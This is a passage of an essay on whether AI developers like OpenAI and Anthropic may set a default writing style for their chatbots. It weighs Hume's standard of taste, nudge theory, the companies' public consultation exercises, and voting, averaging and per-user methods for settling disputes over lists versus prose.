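If all five are true, a company that chooses prose does not wrong the people who wanted lists. The company is presumably free by law to choose prose either way, but it is unclear whether those people have good reason to accept the decision.

### Qualified judges

In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", the philosopher David Hume examined the idea that taste has no correct answers. On that view, beauty exists only in the mind, so nobody's feeling can be mistaken. Hume replied that people don't really believe this, because they would find it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal. His standard was the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

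He explained fine perception with a story adapted from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The two men had tasted something real that the others had missed.

A developer's style team has some of the qualifications Hume required of a critic. Its members read far more chatbot answers than most people do, and they compare them regularly. The developer could test their perception by asking them to predict which of two layouts will let readers find a fact faster, then timing the readers. If the team predicted better than ordinary raters, that would be evidence of its finer perception, as the key in the barrel was for the wine tasters in Hume's example.

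Freedom from prejudice is harder to establish. Long answers cost the company money, and a friendly manner may keep people talking. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI cites a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that does them no good. The team may well keep this commitment, but it still works for a company with a stake in the outcome.

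Practice can also mislead. Hume thought a critic had to judge a work from the point of view of its intended audience, but someone who reads hundreds of answers a day will tire of a phrase that a person who asks one question a month has never noticed. Agreement within a single team is also not the joint verdict Hume wanted, which was the agreement of good critics wherever they lived. Colleagues in one company may share habits that none of them can see.

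Hume's essay nevertheless gives the developer some support. He accepted that two kinds of difference would remain even among good critics, one due to temperament and the other to the customs of an age or country. A reader might love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age. Hume also wrote that some people prefer "conciseness and energy" while others delight in a rich and copious style, which is close to the most common dispute among raters. He thought it pointless to argue about such preferences because no standard could decide them.

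Many disputes over length and lists are partly about what a reader needs, so some answers are better than others. The remaining disputes probably have no correct answer, but this helps the developer less than it seems to, because the developer's answer isn't correct either. A company can defend a default as the work of experts or say that the matter is only one of taste, but it can't use both defences for the same rule. If it says the matter is one of taste, its authority needs a basis other than expertise.

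### Every reply has some style

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria whose manager has to put the food in some order. Customers take more of whatever is easy to see and reach, so any arrangement, even a random one, influences what they eat. Similarly, a chatbot's answer about sleep has to be prose, a list or some mixture, and a developer that withdraws its written rules still influences which format people get.

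This premise is true, but it shows only that each reply must have a style, not that all replies must have the same one. The cafeteria has one counter for everybody, while a chatbot could use a different style for each user. The developer does have to choose a policy, but that policy could be to write as the user writes or to ask new users what they like.

### Consistency within an account and across accounts

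A newspaper reader sees dozens of articles by different writers in one issue and would notice if each writer used different spelling, but a chatbot user sees only their own conversations. If the answers they get always put the main point first and the caveats last, they learn where to look, and it hardly matters to them if a stranger's answers are arranged differently.

The usefulness of consistency is therefore mainly a reason to keep each person's answers stable from day to day. It is at least as strong a reason against updates that change everyone's style overnight as it is for a common default. A teacher may want a whole class to see similar answers, but a school could arrange that with a single class setting.

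OpenAI's argument from predictability doesn't require one style for everybody, because a default that depends on the task or on what the user has asked for can be just as predictable. People can learn a rule such as "lists for steps, prose for advice" or "lists for those who have asked for them".

### Who is publishing the answer

An editor chooses a newspaper's style because the newspaper is answerable for what it prints. Its readers also chose the newspaper, usually after seeing what it was like, so tabloid readers don't expect the prose of a law journal. More than a billion people use AI assistants, for recipes, contracts, love letters and homework. They didn't choose an assistant for its style, and most of them probably started with the first one they heard of.

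The comparison with a newspaper fails most clearly when the user publishes the text. If a user asks for a letter to a landlord, the letter goes out under the user's name, and the developer has no more claim to decide its style than a typewriter maker would. The claim is stronger when the chatbot speaks for itself, as in a greeting or an explanation. A ban on emoji is easy to defend in the chatbot's greetings, as part of the product's manner, but not in a birthday message that the user will send to a niece.

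OpenAI's 2025 Spec predicts that AI will become a foundational technology, like the basic infrastructure of the internet, and gives this as a reason for imposing few unbreakable rules. People generally expect infrastructure to serve whatever purposes they choose. A telephone company may choose its dialling tone, but its customers would object if it altered their calls to make them more cheerful.

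The company also seems to claim less authority than the premise would give it. According to Newsroom America, under the October 2026 revision OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. On that division, OpenAI's right to choose a style is a right to set a default, which applies until someone with a better claim asks for something else. That right is modest and easy to grant, provided that asking changes the style.

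### Changing the style

Thaler and Sunstein say that a default that respects choice must not forbid any option and must be easy and inexpensive to avoid. It should also leave people better off by their own judgement. They borrow a further test from the philosopher John Rawls, that an institution should not influence people in ways it would be unwilling to defend in public.

A default of prose passes the first of these tests if the chatbot writes a list whenever someone asks for one. It fails if the chatbot agrees and then goes back to paragraphs, because the user has to keep asking. It also fails in practice for people who don't know they can ask, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of them there are.

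A written rule can meet the test of publicity more easily. When OpenAI had a published rule on curiosity, critics could object to its verdict on the dry explanation of encryption, and the company would have had to defend or change the rule. An instruction that only raters see might be just as reasonable, but the public can't ask the developer to defend something it doesn't know about.

In a 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein suggested several ways to pick a default. A planner might choose what most people would choose if forced to decide, choose what the fewest people would later reject, or make everyone decide for themselves. The first two favour the majority. Thaler and Sunstein could accept that because the minority can easily opt out, so the whole defence depends on opting out staying easy.

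### Leaving for a rival

Competition is supposed to protect anyone whom the settings don't help. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gave companies that build on its models broad latitude over their own chatbots, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules would be "less competitive in an open market". OpenAI said this about its customers, such as a shop with a help desk, and did not apply it to itself. The claim is doubtful even for the shop, since few people choose where to buy shoes by how the help desk writes.

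The remark is more plausible for general assistants, because they have rivals with different style rules. Suppose 60% of people want prose, 40% want lists, and nothing else matters to them. If three companies all offer prose, they split the 60% evenly and get 20% each. A fourth company that offered lists would get 40%, so somebody would soon serve the minority.

Users choose a product as a whole. A programmer may put up with unwanted emoji because the code is good, and an office worker may have to use whatever the employer has bought. People who leave can also lose saved instructions and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and may have to learn new habits. If someone cancels a subscription without saying why, the company may never connect the loss with the chatbot's use of bullet points.

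Users can make a company reverse a visible change when many of them object to it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days of removing it. Users whom the default has never suited, such as those who would always have liked shorter answers, are much less likely to start a protest because they haven't lost anything they can point to.

The five premises therefore support only part of the conclusion. They show that a developer may choose a default style for its chatbot's own replies, as long as people can see what the default is and easily change it, but not that it may impose a uniform style or decide how users write to other people. A developer can't justify a choice of taste by being right, so how it makes the choice also matters.

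### Who writes the rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. This argument suits disputes of taste particularly well, since a fair process may be the only thing the losing side can be asked to respect.

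OpenAI said in March 2026 that any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and that people from a broad range of departments approve the final text. Dozens have written parts of it, and many more have given their views, including researchers, engineers, lawyers and communications staff. The company called it a "pleasant surprise" that real consensus is often possible, especially when people have to write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete.

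This method should work well for part of the dispute over length. One colleague may fear that answers will stop halfway, while another fears that they will be too thin to use. Once they write both fears down, they may find that they disagree about only a few cases. The method should work less well for the encryption example, because someone who finds "That's the clever part!" tiresome will still find it tiresome after reading a fair account of the trade-off between interest and restraint, and consensus may mean only that one side stopped objecting.

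Employees' agreement is also weak evidence about users, because employees know the product unusually well and work for the same company. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has asked for more information about how the company gathers input. For style rules, it would help to know who proposed a rule, what the objections were, and whether anyone tried it on readers before OpenAI approved it.

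Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also has many authors, and credits people inside and outside the company as well as several Claude models. A model can point out that a passage is unclear, but its taste is weak independent evidence because its preferences come from training that the company designed. Anthropic regards the constitution as the final authority over its other guidance, but most of Claude's rules on lists and emoji are in the system prompts, and the constitution's credits don't show who wrote those prompts.

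An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that such documents do not come from a democratic process that would signal the consent of the people they affect. It also cites Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed, who pointed out that no independent outside body decides disputes over how to interpret the documents. Requiring a democratic process or outside review is excessive for rules about bullet points. Newspapers set their own comma rules without a public vote, and an outside body to settle disputes over emoji would be more trouble than any mistake it could correct. The objection has more force for rules that affect what people believe or whether they seek help.

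A written decision does have one advantage over leaving the matter to raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds written principles easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Readers can argue against a rule such as "use prose for short answers", whereas a hundred thousand unexplained votes give them no stated principle to dispute.

### What the public consultations asked

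Both companies have asked the public for their views. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed some proposed rules and the behaviour of its models. OpenAI made some changes to the Spec in response, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Collective alignment* (August 2025), opens by stating that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and calls a model's defaults "powerful". OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom were in the United States. Each person received 5 to 20 requests, each with four possible answers. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had prepared and wrote criteria of their own.

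OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI pointed out, the model's earlier training had used data about human preferences, which may explain some of the agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

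Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposals. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI used the public's input as evidence for its own decision and did not check the final wording with participants.

OpenAI chose requests from "value-sensitive" subjects, so participants probably didn't have to choose between two layouts of the same advice. That is a pity, because most style rules were at the two lowest levels of authority, and OpenAI said public input was more likely to change rules at lower levels. Some participants may have mentioned length or tone when they explained their rankings, and researchers could check this in the data OpenAI has published.

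Anthropic's exercise came earlier and gave participants more freedom. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to ask Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang and colleagues report that 1,002 people proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with. Several were about politics, rights or danger, and one was about not sounding threatening, but none was about format or length.

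Some participants raised the subject themselves, asking for "clear and concise answers" and for an AI that is easy to understand. The organisers merged these two statements, and the resulting public constitution includes a principle on being easily understandable. It also includes one on giving answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. The statement "AI should have emotion" was left out because too few people agreed with it.

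The organisers might have removed more specific requests. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, they removed statements about product capabilities, along with hateful, irrelevant and duplicate ones, leaving only 275. A moderator could easily have classed "use fewer bullet points" as a remark about the product and deleted it.

The project also showed that written principles do not fully determine a model's style. The first models Anthropic trained for it, including one trained on the public's principles, were annoying. An early model might answer "hey" by apologizing for its previous responses, though there had been none. No participant had voted for this behavior. Anthropic traced it to too many examples about harmlessness in the training data and gave those examples less weight, without a vote by the participants.

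Two later Anthropic projects had a broader reach but even less to do with style. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about how good character forms and how an AI might keep to its values under pressure. Anthropic plans to talk next to writers and psychologists, who might have more to say about tone. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews in which an AI system asked Claude users in 159 countries, in 70 languages, about their hopes and worries.

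| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Was style a topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot studies, reported February 2025 | About 1,000 people | Reviewed behaviour and proposed rules | Not stated |
| OpenAI's survey, August 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers to value-sensitive requests | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Proposed rules and voted on them | Only where participants raised it |
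| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | More than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | Discussed moral character | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's interviews | Claude users in 159 countries | Described hopes and worries | Apparently not |

Neither company seems to have asked the public directly whether a chatbot should use lists, how long its answers should be or when it may use emoji. Companies may see these questions as too small for a public consultation. They are also the questions ordinary users have the most experience with, and no expert can overrule users on them. Asking is feasible, since PRISM asked 1,500 people to describe their ideal chatbot.

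Constantin reported that when OpenAI published the revised Spec in October 2026, it invited the public to say where they disagreed with the Spec's balance. The invitation covers style in principle, but OpenAI had already retired most of its detailed guidance on style, so readers had little to disagree with. A useful consultation would now have to show people an assistant's answers instead of rules.

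### Four ways to settle a dispute over lists

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for everyday advice. Sixty have a lasting taste for prose and 40 for lists, and the two formats work equally well for them. A developer that doesn't want to decide by itself has at least four alternatives.

| Method | What the 40 who like lists get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Prose, unless they ask for something else | The same people may lose on every rule |
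| Averaging | Lists if they care much more than the others, or a mixture | The compromise may suit nobody |
| A style for each user | Lists, once the model knows | New users and wrong guesses |
| Several published styles | Lists, after one choice | Tastes that match none of the styles |

Under a **majority vote**, everyone gets prose. This serves the larger group, and losing one vote is easy to bear, but the problem grows with the number of rules. If three rules each split users 60 to 40, and tastes on one are unrelated to tastes on the others, only 0.6³, or about 22%, of users win every vote, and about 6% lose all three. If tastes go together, so that people who like lists also like emoji and short answers, the result is harsher because the same 40% lose every time.

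A vote can protect minorities by demanding more than a majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes Anthropic's public constitution as a kind of majority rule, but the organisers set a higher bar than that. They first used participants' votes to sort them into groups with similar opinions, which produced two groups. For each statement they took the share of each group likely to agree and multiplied the shares together:

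consensus score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Huang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring statements until they had as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which set the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. If 95% of the people who like prose and 10% of those who like lists accepted "use prose for short answers", the rule would score 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and fail, and a rule for lists would fail too. "Give clear answers" might get 90% in each group and pass with 0.81, but both sides could claim to be following it.

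So this method keeps the majority from imposing prose on the minority but still leaves the decision to the developer. How well it protects the minority also depends on how people are grouped. If a style that 12% of people hate has 88% support in each of two groups, its score is 0.88², or about 0.77, and it passes. If those 12% formed their own group, the score would be close to zero. Grouping people by their votes on politics and rights may not separate out those who dislike bullet points.

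**Averaging.** The developer could ask people to rate each format out of ten instead of counting votes. Suppose the 60 give prose 6 and lists 5, because they hardly mind, while the 40 give prose 3 and lists 8. Prose averages 4.8 and lists 6.2, so everyone gets lists. Averaging can let a minority with strong feelings win, which a vote would not. But people use rating scales differently, and someone who gives only 1s and 10s will have more influence than someone who cares just as much but gives moderate ratings.

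Averaging the answers themselves works worse. A 200-word answer is halfway between one of 50 words and one of 350, and it might be acceptable to both sides or too long for one and too thin for the other. Prose and lists have no halfway point, and giving the same advice in a sentence and then in bullets would probably annoy all 100 people.

The chatbot could instead choose the format at random, using prose 60% of the time and lists 40%. This would disappoint more people than always using prose, even though it looks fair, and nobody could predict the format of the next answer. If each person asks one question, then on average 24 of the 60 who prefer prose get a list and 24 of the 40 who prefer lists get prose, so 48 people are disappointed instead of 40.

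**A style for each user.** If the model knows which style each user likes, it can give the 40 lists and the 60 prose, so everyone gets what they prefer. Neither a vote nor an average can achieve that. But learning each user's preference is difficult, and it takes more work from people in the minority, because new accounts start with the default and only the users it doesn't suit have to correct it.

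How the model learns what a user prefers also affects whether it respects the user. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Spec about people who might later regret a request, such as one to send an angry email. The model may raise the matter, but it should leave the choice to the user rather than act on its own prediction of it. A model that suspects someone likes lists could apply the same idea by writing one and asking whether to continue. Switching to lists without asking would be quicker, but the user might never learn there was a choice.

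The developer could publish two or three complete sets of rules and let people pick. A "plain" style might use prose except for steps and comparisons, while a "structured" style would use lists wherever they made an answer easier to scan. People who chose the structured style would get answers designed for them throughout, instead of a prose style with exceptions. They would know what to expect, and outsiders could check whether the model follows the rules.

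OpenAI's 2025 survey report mentions similar future work on values, with several defaults that each reflect a different perspective or value system. Offering several defaults is less risky for layout, because two users with different rules on bullet points would still get the same facts. ChatGPT's base styles are already close to this, though people learn less from a name such as "Friendly" than from a page of rules with examples.

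Unless the chatbot asks everyone to choose a style at the start, one style still has to be the default. *Nudge* argues that requiring people to choose works better for simple questions than for complicated ones. Choosing between two versions of the same short answer, shown side by side, is very simple. Choosing among 12 styles, each with three pages of rules, would lead many people to pick the first one listed.

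Small minorities would fare worst. If 5% of people want lists for recipes and long paragraphs for everything else, a developer with three styles may not write one for them. OpenAI has placed its Model Spec in the public domain, so a library, a newspaper or an association of blind readers could rewrite the old style section instead and offer it to users. Users could then save a short version as an instruction.

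For this dispute, published styles look better than the other three methods, especially if the model also follows individual requests. They give the 40 what they want without guesswork, and they keep the rules public. They also rely least on the five premises, since the developer no longer has to show that everybody needs the same style or that it may pick one for them. The developer still decides which styles exist and which one comes first, and those decisions would be the most useful ones to put to the public.
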